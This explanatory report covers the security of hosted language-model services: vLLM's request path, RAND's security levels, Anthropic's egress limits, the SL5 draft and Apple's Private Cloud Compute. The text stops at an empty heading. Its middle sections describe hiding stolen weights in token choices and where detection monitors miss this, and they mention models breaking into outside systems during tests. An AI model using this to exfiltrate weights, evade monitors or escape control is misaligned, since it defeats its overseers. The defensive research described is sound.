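# Security of hosted language-model services: protective architecture, software flaws, misconfiguration and human error

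## How a hosted language-model service works and what can go wrong

A hosted language-model service lets customers use a large language model over the internet while the model stays on the provider's machines. A customer's program sends text and receives text back, and the customer pays by the token, a fragment of a word a few characters long. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the security of such services, points out that few organisations have the accelerators (specialised chips, mostly GPUs), data and engineers needed to train and run large models. Most organisations therefore rent, an arrangement the survey calls model-as-a-service.

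The provider has to protect the model weights, its customers' text and access to the service. The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are usually the provider's most valuable property. Some of the customers' text is confidential, and some people would like to use the service without paying. Security here concerns the machines, programs and people around the model. Tricking the model into giving a forbidden answer is a separate subject, relevant here only where the trick reaches the system that serves the model.

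Providers protect their services partly by arranging machines, keys and permissions so that an intruder finds little to take or cannot carry it away. But every service runs on code with undiscovered flaws, and the people who install it, change it and publish things about it make mistakes. Eight cases help show how much a service's design can protect it despite these flaws and mistakes. Two are protective architectures, from Anthropic and Apple, and six are flaws, leaks and break-ins.

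### The path of a request

Suppose a clinic's program asks a hosted model to summarise a patient's letter. The program assembles the prompt, which is everything the model will receive: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the doctor's question, the letter, and perhaps passages from a database. It attaches an API key, a secret string that proves the clinic has an account. An API key is a type of credential, as are passwords and other keys and tokens that prove a right to use a system. Programs often read credentials from an environment variable, a setting they receive when they start.

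The request goes to a gateway, which checks the key, limits how fast the customer may send requests and counts tokens for the bill. Some gateways belong to the provider. Others belong to the customer or a reseller and forward requests to several providers, so they hold keys for all those providers.

The inference engine runs behind the gateway, where it loads the weights and turns requests into output. vLLM is a popular open-source engine, and Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through its code as of August 2025. A front-end server converts the prompt into tokens and adds an identifier, a timestamp and the customer's settings. If several copies of the engine are running, the server scores each one by multiplying its number of waiting requests by four and adding its number of running requests. It then sends the new request to the copy with the lowest score.

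There the request waits in a queue until the scheduler, the part of the engine that chooses what to run next, picks it. The model first processes all the prompt's tokens, a phase called prefill, and then produces the answer, normally one token per pass. To avoid processing the earlier text again at each pass, the engine stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache, in blocks of 16 tokens by default. It labels each full block with a hash, a short value computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. When a later prompt opens with the same text, the hashes match and the engine reuses the stored blocks. vLLM does this unless the operator turns it off, and the blocks of a finished request stay reusable until the engine needs the space. Intermediate results computed from the clinic's letter can therefore remain in memory after the answer has gone out.

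The accelerators do the computation and have held the weights in memory since the engine started. For speed, the engine joins the requests of many tenants (customers whose requests share machines) into one long sequence, and a mask confines each request's computation to its own tokens. A large model may need several accelerators, sometimes spread across machines. Some services also run prefill on one machine and the rest of the computation on another, sending the KV cache over the network between them. According to vLLM's *Security* guide, all this traffic between machines is insecure by default. The PyTorch library that carries part of it sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks, so the operator has to put the machines on an isolated network.

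The answer returns through the front-end server and the gateway to the clinic's program, which displays it or acts on it. The places where sensitive material usually lies along the way are these, though services differ, above all in how much text they log:

| Step | Weights | Prompts and answers | Logs | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's program | None | Full text, with the documents behind it | The customer's own records | The customer's API key |
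| Gateway | None | Readable text in transit | Caller, time and token counts; sometimes the full text | Records for checking keys; in a forwarding gateway, the providers' keys |
| Front-end server and scheduler | None of their own | Text and tokens in the queue | Identifiers, timings, errors | Keys to internal systems |
| Engine and accelerators | Complete, in memory and in the storage they load from | Tokens and KV cache of many tenants | Performance and error records | Access to the storage that holds the weights |

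Each row is a program, and several programs can share a machine. Gordic describes a two-machine arrangement in which the machine that receives customers' requests also runs copies of the engine. An attacker who takes over the internet-facing program in that arrangement is already on a computer with the weights in its memory.

### Layers and trust boundaries

Zhou and colleagues divide a service into five layers, numbered outward from what the provider owns. Layer 1 is model supply, which covers the training data, the weights, and the versions adapted for customers. Layer 2 is the inference runtime, the engine with its scheduler and KV cache. Layer 3 is the interface, where the gateway checks callers and bills them. Layer 4 is context assembly, where the customer's program puts the prompt together. Layer 5 is the output and whatever people or programs do with it. The clinic's request starts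 in layer 4 and passes through layer 3 to layer 2, where the engine processes it using the weights from layer 1. The response then returns through layer 3 to layer 5.

Between the parties involved run five trust boundaries, lines across which one side has no good reason to take the other on trust:

- Client and interface. Everything an outsider can learn or influence by ordinary use crosses this line, including how long an answer takes.
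- Tenant and tenant. The requests of different customers meet inside the shared engine, where one customer's request can change how fast another's runs.
- Instructions and content within the prompt. The developer's instructions, the user's input and text from web pages or documents deserve different degrees of trust, but they reach the model as tokens in one sequence, and current models have no point at which to enforce the difference.
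- Customer and provider. The customer hands over data and gets back an answer, along with claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used.
- Provider and suppliers. Data, model files and software libraries come in from outside.

The form of deployment determines who controls each layer. With a public API, the provider runs layers 1 to 3 and the customer sees only the interface. A bank or hospital may instead have the weights run in an environment it controls or audits. A customer who buys access through a reseller has to trust the reseller about which model is behind the gateway.

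### What there is to take, and who might take it

The weights are worth stealing because they spare the thief the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens to run a model once somebody has it. An outside attacker can break in to steal the weights, an employee may already have access, and a supplier's software may run on the machine that holds them. A paying customer can also learn a little about them. Zhou and colleagues recount how researchers used the normal interface to recover one layer of OpenAI production models, far short of a working copy, for under $20. Providers then restricted the features that had made this possible.

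Customer data means prompts, uploaded files, conversation histories and answers. It is held in more places than the weights are, as the table shows, and every party can threaten it. An outsider may reach the logs, another tenant may infer text from the timing of the shared engine, and an employee or supplier with access to records may read or lose them. For the customer, the provider is also a potential threat, because an ordinary service receives the text in readable form and the customer cannot check what happens to it afterwards.

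Fine-tuned models are models that the provider has trained further on a customer's own examples. The customer has paid for them, and the provider stores them. The model files can leak, and the models can also reveal the examples they were trained on. Fine-tuning data is small and repetitive, which, according to the survey, puts it at greater risk of extraction than the original training data.

Outsiders usually abuse paid access with a stolen key, which lets them use the service for free on somebody else's account. A provider or reseller can also cheat, by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises or by overcounting tokens. The survey cites a mid-2024 audit in which 11 of 31 endpoints, run by nine providers of Meta's Llama models, gave output that differed statistically from that of Meta's published weights. This does not prove fraud, since a provider may have compressed the model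 to save memory. Customers who looked only at single answers would not have noticed the difference.

An attacker can use source code to work out where to look for flaws, and the code can also contain the techniques that make a model good. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), stresses that such techniques are hard to confine to one place because they are found in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can be enough to pass one on. Employees handle source code every day and suppliers contribute to it, so either can leak it without having to break in.

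The survey's list of adversaries is narrower than this. It covers people who query the model, customize it or plant content for it to read; people who observe the shared engine or the network traffic; dishonest providers; and attackers in the supply chain. It has no separate class for employees and excludes general cloud security, so it doesn't really cover an attacker who finds an unsecured database. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes much of what the survey omits, with separate entries for flawed code, exposed credentials, incorrect configuration, stray copies and bribed staff.

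### Three sources of residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after protections are in place. In a hosted service, much of it comes from software vulnerabilities, misconfiguration and human error. A software vulnerability is a flaw in code that lets an attacker do what the code should forbid. Misconfiguration is the unsafe setup of sound software. Human error is a slip by a person in an otherwise working procedure. People also write the flawed code and choose the unsafe settings, so the easiest way to classify an incident is by whether a code fix, a different setting or a procedure that catches the slip would prevent it from happening again.

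Three invented incidents show the difference between a vulnerability, a misconfiguration and human error. In the first, a gateway checks that a caller has an account but not that the saved conversation they request is theirs, so anyone who changes a number in the web address can read a stranger's text. This is a vulnerability, and every company that runs the gateway has it until the developers correct the code. In the second, a company keeps customers' fine-tuned models in a storage service whose access controls work correctly, but has set them to let anyone on the internet read the files. This is a misconfiguration, because the software works as designed and the fault is in the company's settings. In the third, a support engineer means to send a customer an extract of that customer's logs but attaches another customer's file. This is human error, because the code and settings were both correct.

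Some incidents involve both a vulnerability and a misconfiguration. For example, a bug might let anyone use an engine's maintenance port without a password, while the company's firewall leaves that port open to the internet although the manual says to keep it private. The bug is the vulnerability and the firewall rule is the misconfiguration, and correcting either would keep an intruder out. An advisory in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a similar case in an older version of the vLLM engine running across several machines. The maintainers judged the fix too invasive for a component that was already off by default, so they left the flaw in place and advised users to keep the machines on a secure network. Anyone still running that version has to rely on correct configuration for protection.

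Whether a weakness counts as a software flaw or a misconfiguration can also depend on the documentation. An operator of vLLM can require an API key, but the server checks it only for addresses that begin with certain prefixes. vLLM's developers list others on the same server that stay open, including one that gives the same access to the model as the protected addresses, one that pauses the service and one that updates the weights. They recommend a reverse proxy, a program in front of the server that lets through only requests to approved addresses. Because this behaviour is documented, an operator who exposes the server and relies on the key alone has misconfigured it, though it is fair to put part of the blame on the default.

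No provider can expect to eliminate software flaws, misconfiguration or human error. RAND counted almost 30,000 software vulnerabilities in a decade with a severity score of 9 or more out of 10. Many flaws this severe allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own commands on someone else's machine over a network. Releasing a fix does not guarantee protection. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. Misconfiguration and human error take even less skill to exploit. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exposed credentials and misconfigurations as usable by the least capable class of attacker, because such attacks succeed through failures in the defender's people and processes.

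### RAND's five security levels

Companies and governments often describe the protection of weights using RAND's 2024 scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5. RAND defines each security level (SL) by the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop, and describes each attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
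|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who take opportunities as they come | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure |
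| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand specialists, years, up to $1 billion |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has the measures of SL1 and SL2. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers its level is meant for, while at SL5 one could only "plausibly" claim that the system stops most operations by the attackers at that level. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

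The scale is based on expert judgement, drawn from 32 interviews and a review of past attacks, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3's measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Protection at any level is also limited by the easiest route to the weights. An attacker can bypass all the defences around the main copy by stealing a single forgotten copy from a poorly guarded machine.

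A security level describes how well model weights are protected against theft. RAND expressly excluded the confidentiality of training data and source code, the availability of the service and the misuse of legitimate access. The levels also do not cover customers' prompts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build a parallel scale for techniques and note that one company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques. A provider could likewise protect its weights against foreign intelligence services while storing customers' conversations in a database that an amateur could access.

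Protecting a model's weights well does not also protect users' data, partly because the weights are much larger and rarely need to leave the building. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so a defender can watch for large outgoing transfers or block them. A patient's letter takes up a few kilobytes, and the service has to send out answers about it to be useful.

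## Anthropic's protection of model weights: limits on outgoing data and on single-person access

Part of the security at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, relies on the difference in size between model weights and answers. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. This level comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which at the time required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, and does not correspond to RAND's SL3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could not rule out that the new model needed these protections, which are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had a reason to guard the weights besides their training cost, because a thief who ran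 a stolen copy elsewhere would escape the filters and monitoring around the hosted model.

### The measures of May 2025

The security side of ASL-3 has more than 100 controls. Most are good practice at any careful company, but Anthropic describes its egress limits as more unusual. These cap how much data can leave a machine or network in a given time. Anthropic applied them to the environments that hold the weights, so that a large copy would take a long time and show up as unusual traffic, which security systems could then block. In its announcement, Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expected to lower them until even an intruder who had broken into much of its system would find it very difficult to get the weights out before somebody noticed. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out which data was leaving its systems and why, which made suspicious traffic easier to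 recognise.

Two-party authorisation means that nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person has to approve the request when it is made. The permission expires after a limited time. A criminal who has taken over one employee's account therefore still needs a colleague's approval. The control is weaker if the second person approves requests out of habit, and it fails if the two are working together.

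An intruder who takes over a machine running the inference engine can read the weights from its memory without a second person's approval. Limits on outgoing data matter most in this situation, because the intruder still has to move the weights out.

Anthropic also allows only approved programs to run on its employees' devices. This allowlist blocks less sophisticated malware but offers little protection against a flaw in an approved program. For code repositories that contain weights or security systems, the company requires extra reviews of some changes and a cryptographic signature on each one, which makes it harder to add malicious code unnoticed. For monitoring, it collects security logs in one place, raises automatic alerts on unusual behaviour and sets up decoys that no honest employee would have a reason to access.

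### Whom the measures were meant to stop

ASL-3 was designed to stop politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. It also covered state-sponsored hackers who used broad, untargeted attacks. Anthropic excluded states that target it specifically and around ten non-state groups that it thought had comparable means.

The ASL-3 standard also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined by access rather than skill. An insider counts as sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. Basic insiders have no access to these systems. The standard therefore left out the employees best placed to steal the weights. Two-party authorisation still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not claim that ASL-3 would stop them. ASL-3 is narrower on this point than RAND's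 SL3, which does include insiders.

Anthropic excluded the most capable attackers because it thought the model would probably not add much to their ability to do harm. That argument is reasonable for weapons, but it does not address the possibility that a foreign government might also want a leading model for its commercial value or to speed up its own research.

Most of the evidence that the controls work comes from Anthropic. Outside auditors reviewed an early design and suggested improvements, and the company hires people to attack its systems, but its report does not include their findings. According to the report, 5.2% of employees worked in security or related jobs, at the low end of the 5–10% range anticipated in the standard. The ASL-3 security standard also covers only model weights. A later section covers Anthropic's publishing mistakes and the access that outsiders gained through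 a vendor, both in 2026.

### Why size helps the defender

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), each stored in one byte. Its weights then take up one terabyte (1 TB). The table shows how long it would take to transfer them out by different routes. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any company's system.

| Route out | Rate | Time to send 1 TB |
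|---|---|---|
| Fast connection | 1 Gbit/s | About 2.2 hours |
| Connection with an egress limit | 10 Mbit/s | About 9 days |
| Text output of one server (5,000 tokens a second, 4 bytes each) | 20 kB/s | About 19 months |
| Text output of 1,000 such servers | 20 MB/s | About 14 hours |
| Text output of 10,000 such servers | 200 MB/s | About 83 minutes |

On the fast connection, a thief could copy the weights in one evening, after the staff have gone home. The limit of 10 Mbit/s would stretch this to nine days, giving the defenders more time to notice. Through a server that can send out only the text of its answers, it would take over a year and a half, by which time the model may be out of date.

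The last two rows show how quickly the advantage disappears when an attacker controls many servers. Each server can stay within its own limit while sending a different part of the weights, so the provider also has to limit the total sent by all servers. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter halves every time listed in the table, and a thief may accept the slight loss of quality.

Providers also need to move weights themselves. Opening a new data centre means copying the whole model to it, which requires a route that can carry terabytes. An attacker who can use that route, or disguise a theft as a routine copy, avoids the limit. In 2025 Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls as remaining work. Limits on network traffic also do not stop someone from walking out with a storage drive.

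### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A hosted service can block most outgoing traffic, but it has to send its answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an intruder who controls an inference server and hides pieces of the weights in those answers. Hiding a message in innocent-looking material is called steganography.

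A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "short" and "brief" would both fit, the intruder can choose "short" to send a 0 and "brief" to send a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary account collects the answers and decodes them. Each answer reads normally, so a filter that looks for strange text is unlikely to flag it.

The proposed defence relies on the engine choosing between tokens with pseudorandom numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called the seed. A separate trusted server with the same prompt, weights and seed can work out which token the engine should have chosen at every position and compare it with the token the customer received. This check takes less computation than producing the answer, because the server can process the finished text in one pass.

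Small rounding differences between GPUs complicate the comparison, because even on uncompromised servers they can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each difference was on an uncompromised server and calculated how much information an attacker could hide within the normal variation. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, their method cut the amount that could leak to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends 1,000 GB of answers a day would take over 200 days instead of about one.

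That traffic is equivalent to about 580 of the servers in the table. At this scale, the service sends out as much data in a day as the model contains, so the weights' size alone no longer protects them. The 200-fold slowdown restores much of that protection. The paper's abstract gives the resulting false-alarm rate as below 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. The difference matters for a busy service because its staff would have to investigate the alarms.

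A 2026 follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr), tested raising an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classified as dangerous. This rule raised false alarms on nearly every stream of honest answers and completely missed the simpler of two attacks. The 2025 paper had not specified when to raise an alarm, so the result is stronger evidence against this rule than against checking answers in general. Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers.

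The follow-up gathers evidence over many answers instead. Between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one token that differed from the recomputed one, depending on the model, so a difference alone means little. A difference where the two leading tokens were far from tied is more suspicious. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and after each answer multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly each answer changes the score. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, an answer with a suspicious difference multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. The monitor keeps seven such scores, each with its own definition of "far from tied", and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. The settings keep the chance of ever raising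 a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided the prompts, model and serving software stay like those used to calibrate it.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models with up to 32 billion parameters. When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor detected every simulated attack and raised no false alarms. Detection took a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. An attacker who knows the seed can hide data only where tokens are nearly tied, which is slower but looks much more like normal variation. On one model the monitor caught every such attack at 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

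At that second rate, a single server from the table would need more than 1,600 years to leak 1 TB, but 10,000 servers would need about two months. The experiment did not test whether an attack could remain undetected for that long. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, which one server produces in less than two seconds. Checking answers can therefore make the theft of a large model very slow, but it does little to protect small secrets such as a password or a patient's letter.

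### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is instead built around a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk.

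The ASL-3 controls remained in force. In its roadmap, Anthropic promises to keep its protections for the relevant models at least as rigorous, but adds that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". The roadmap's goals can change. The current security goal is to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements by July 2027, and the public version omits some details to avoid helping attackers.

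Anthropic's practical changes went further than its policy. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide effort that began in early April. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and employees were running large numbers of autonomous AI agents inside its network. The company cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and required internal services to verify each other's identity.

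Blocking by default complements the 2025 egress limits on how much data can leave. It restricts where the data can go, so an intruder must also find an approved destination. The post appeared a month after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. The company says its internal security did not contribute to those incidents, which happened in another firm's test environment where internet access had been left open by mistake. The incidents did add to its worry that a model might one day try to break out of Anthropic's own systems.

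Anthropic has also been testing whether it could completely isolate the machines that hold the weights from outside networks. In May it doubted that this was feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow work, and it planned to run some inference systems in isolation soon. The same update describes a working prototype that checks whether answers from the live service come from a particular set of weights, an approach closely related to the research on hidden messages. The company now signs all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare, harmless fault.

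### RAND's attack vectors and the SL5 standard

RAND's 2024 report on model weights lists 38 distinct attack vectors for stealing them. Many end with the attacker sending a very large file out over the network. An egress limit, which caps outgoing data, can therefore stop a theft even when the defender did not foresee how the attacker would get in. It does not stop thefts that avoid the network, which need separate controls.

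The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) shows how much more it might take to stop the most capable states. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies. It thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security among its contributors, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The table compares Anthropic's 2025 measures with those in the draft for some of the main routes of attack.

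| Route to the weights | Anthropic's ASL-3 measures | What the SL5 draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | Allowlist on employees' devices; reviewed and signed code | Only tested and signed code near the weights; no interactive programming there |
| Stolen credentials | Physical security keys; a second approver; access that expires | A specially vetted custodian involved in every operation on the weights |
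| Disloyal staff | Controls aimed at basic insiders | Five levels of vetting and monitoring; two authorised people present at all times |
| Copying over the network | Preliminary egress limits | No connection to outside networks; a bandwidth cap enforced by hardware |
| Stray copies and bulk transfers | Restricted storage locations | Large transfers only on encrypted physical media |
| Physical access | Office security and secure destruction of media | Hardened buildings, shielded racks and tamper-resistant chips |
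| Compromised suppliers | Vetted vendors; checks on software packages | Inspection of hardware; security terms that bind subcontractors |

The draft centres on "weight enclaves", isolated areas that contain only the systems that need the weights. Each enclave must fit within a single facility. A hardware device limits how much data can leave the enclave, so the limit holds even if an attacker controls all the software inside. Anything too large for the connection must travel on an encrypted drive, which prevents bulk transfers from becoming a way around the limit but would make it much harder to train one model across several sites.

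The cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that needs to leave, and the draft says that other controls are necessary otherwise. A popular hosted service sends out too much data for the cap to work, as in Rinberg and colleagues' example of 1,000 GB a day. The public also cannot reach any part of the SL5 network, which is meant for a company that uses its most powerful model internally, mainly to automate AI research. The draft argues that the value will increasingly come from this internal use. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, listed as an open question whether a company could continue to serve a model at all under SL5. A company that wants to sell access to its best model may therefore have to accept weaker protection for it.

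Some of the requirements take years to meet. Shielding against electromagnetic signals, which can reveal what a computer is processing, should be installed while the building is being constructed. The chips need their own protected identity, control over who can read their memory, and resistance to physical tampering. Manufacturers have to include these features before they finalise their chip designs, so AI companies need to ask for them long before they buy. Existing chips offer some of this through confidential computing, which the section on Apple's Private Cloud Compute explains. According to the draft, however, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial products do not claim to withstand physical attacks. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six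 months of deciding to do so.

The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help. It also leaves open whether any long-distance connection can be made safe from the most capable states, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series.

Outsiders cannot say exactly how far the companies are from SL5. Thiergart estimated in her talk that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 measures and some well behind. She stressed that this was her own assessment and that no company had published such a rating. Her estimate also predates Anthropic's 2026 work. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5, and considers it likely that AI will automate much of AI research before anyone reaches that level.

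Common standards are still at an early stage. For a July 2026 workshop on data-centre security, NIST (2026), the American standards agency, scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and its own framework. That month it also published a first draft of Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which looks for security gaps in AI data centres by comparing them with traditional supercomputing centres. Until such standards are finished and independent auditors apply them, claims about a company's security level will be hard to check.

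### The cost to research

Strict controls can slow the work they are meant to protect. Researchers need to try new code, inspect models and share results, and a company that requires approval for every step may fall behind its competitors. Thiergart, who supports much stronger security, said that dividing information as strictly as American government programmes do would have a prohibitive cost for AI companies. Anthropic's effort in 2026 took about 150 product engineers off their normal work, moved some researchers to security and safeguards, and paused most new product features.

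One way to limit the delays caused by security measures is to apply the strictest rules to as few systems as possible. In the SL5 draft, researchers can still experiment quickly on the wider internal network, and only code that has to access the weights goes through full testing and signing. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine code changes, which saves some of the time that the extra checks take. Work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training and studying a model's inner workings, would still be slower, and Anthropic's tests of isolated environments are partly meant to measure by how much.

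Confining the weights is possible because they are files that a company can count and keep in a few places. The techniques used to build a model are spread far more widely, and egress limits do little to protect them. Thiergart mentioned a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. At one megabyte each, 500 such documents would pass through a 10 Mbit/s limit in less than seven minutes, and an idea that fits in a few lines of code would pass almost instantly.

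Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 attack vectors for design knowledge and mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing the information so that few people or systems have all of it. At the lower levels, this mostly means giving employees access only to what their work requires. Protection against the most capable states could mean isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers would then find it harder to learn from colleagues on other projects, so protecting design knowledge this way interferes with ordinary research far more than limiting outgoing data does.

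## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: a service built so that its operator cannot read requests

A patient's letter is small enough to pass through almost any limit on outbound data, so protecting it means controlling who can read it. Encryption protects the letter on its way to the provider, but the inference engine needs readable text. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but the American security company Trail of Bits judged in *PCC* (2024) that it could not yet handle large language models. The letter therefore has to be readable somewhere inside the data centre.

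Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. It aims to keep users' text from everyone else, including Apple employees with administrative access to the servers. PCC is an example of confidential computing, which runs code in hardware that keeps memory unreadable to the machine's operator. It also uses remote attestation, in which the hardware provides signed proof of the software it is running, so the user's device can check the server before sending anything.

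### Limiting what anyone can read

A PCC node, or server, keeps a request only until it has returned the answer, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*. The program that runs the model then deletes the data, and the node periodically replaces the areas of memory used to process it in case any data remains. The node also encrypts its data volume with a random key that it discards at every restart, which makes anything left there unreadable. Between restarts, deletion depends on the software working correctly.

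In an ordinary data centre, engineers can investigate an outage through a remote shell, which lets them type commands on a running server and read almost anything on it. Apple left remote shells and debugging tools out of PCC. It also left out general-purpose logging, so a node can send out only the kinds of logs and measurements that Apple specified and reviewed in advance. As a result, an engineer cannot copy users' text by accident, and a criminal who steals an engineer's password gains far less than at an ordinary service. Some faults presumably take longer to diagnose without these tools.

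Apple assumes that a very capable attacker might still take over a few nodes, perhaps by tampering with the hardware, so it tries to prevent the attacker from steering a particular person's requests to them. Each request carries a single-use token that shows it is legitimate without identifying the user. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. Apple's load balancer, which distributes the requests, selects a group of nodes for the device without information that identifies the user. The device then encrypts the request so that only those nodes can decrypt it.

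Suppose there were 1,000 nodes and each request went to a random group of 20. An attacker who controlled one node could decrypt about 2% of all requests, but could not ensure that a particular politician's requests were among them. To target the politician by internet address, the attacker would need to compromise both the relay and the load balancer. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, names Fastly and Cloudflare as the relay operators. It notes that if they colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and route that person's requests to a compromised node.

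### Remote attestation, step by step

Before sending any text, the user's device can use remote attestation to check which software Apple's servers run. Without this check, users would have to take Apple's word for it, and these protections would be hard to believe.

When a node starts, it computes hashes of the software it loads. These hashes, called the measurement, identify the exact software, because changing even one byte would produce a different hash. The node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it, and it blocks any additions while running, so the measurement stays accurate. The measured software may still contain mistakes.

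The node's hardware then signs the measurement using the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's chips whose keys are designed never to leave it. A valid signature shows that the measurement came from hardware that Apple certified, provided nobody has extracted the key. Users must still trust Apple to build the chips honestly and certify only genuine nodes. To make tampering harder, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server. Several Apple teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process.

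Next, the user's device compares the measurement with a public log of approved software. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot remove one without detection. This makes it difficult to run a special version of the software that secretly copies some users' requests, because that version's measurement would also have to appear in the log.

Software can appear in the log without anyone outside Apple having examined it. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first, so a version could process requests for weeks before researchers can inspect it. Apple releases every version in compiled form, which is harder to study than source code, and publishes the source of only some security-critical parts.

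If the checks succeed, the device encrypts the request so that only the approved nodes in its group can read it. The load balancer and other data-centre equipment handle only encrypted data and a little routing information. This protection depends on the device carrying out the checks properly, and Apple also writes the device's software. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists the checking program among the components with public source code, so researchers can at least examine it.

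### Private Cloud Compute in 2026

Apple built its current server models in collaboration with Google. Apple runs two of them on its own chips: AFM 3 Cloud, its main language model, and ADM 3 Cloud, which creates and edits images. The third and most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA accelerators in Google's data centres and handles complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses other software.

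Apple therefore now has to protect its users' data from the company that owns the data center. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, describes how Apple combines NVIDIA's confidential computing, Google's Titan security chip and Intel's TDX, which shields a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a physical one). Apple keeps a permanent record of the hardware in the fleet that nobody can alter unnoticed. Attestation of any component that could leak user data if compromised must rely on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple also controls the software, and its devices reject any version it has not approved.

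At the time of the announcement, this part of PCC did not yet have all its protections. Apple planned to add the rest gradually during a preview over the summer.

PCC also supports conversations that span several requests. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a new table of contents for Apple's PCC security guide. The table lists an agent that holds conversations over a lasting connection and keeps a limited amount of data between requests. A conversation needs some memory, but text kept between requests is exposed for longer than text the node deletes after one answer.

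### Confidential computing for prompts and weights

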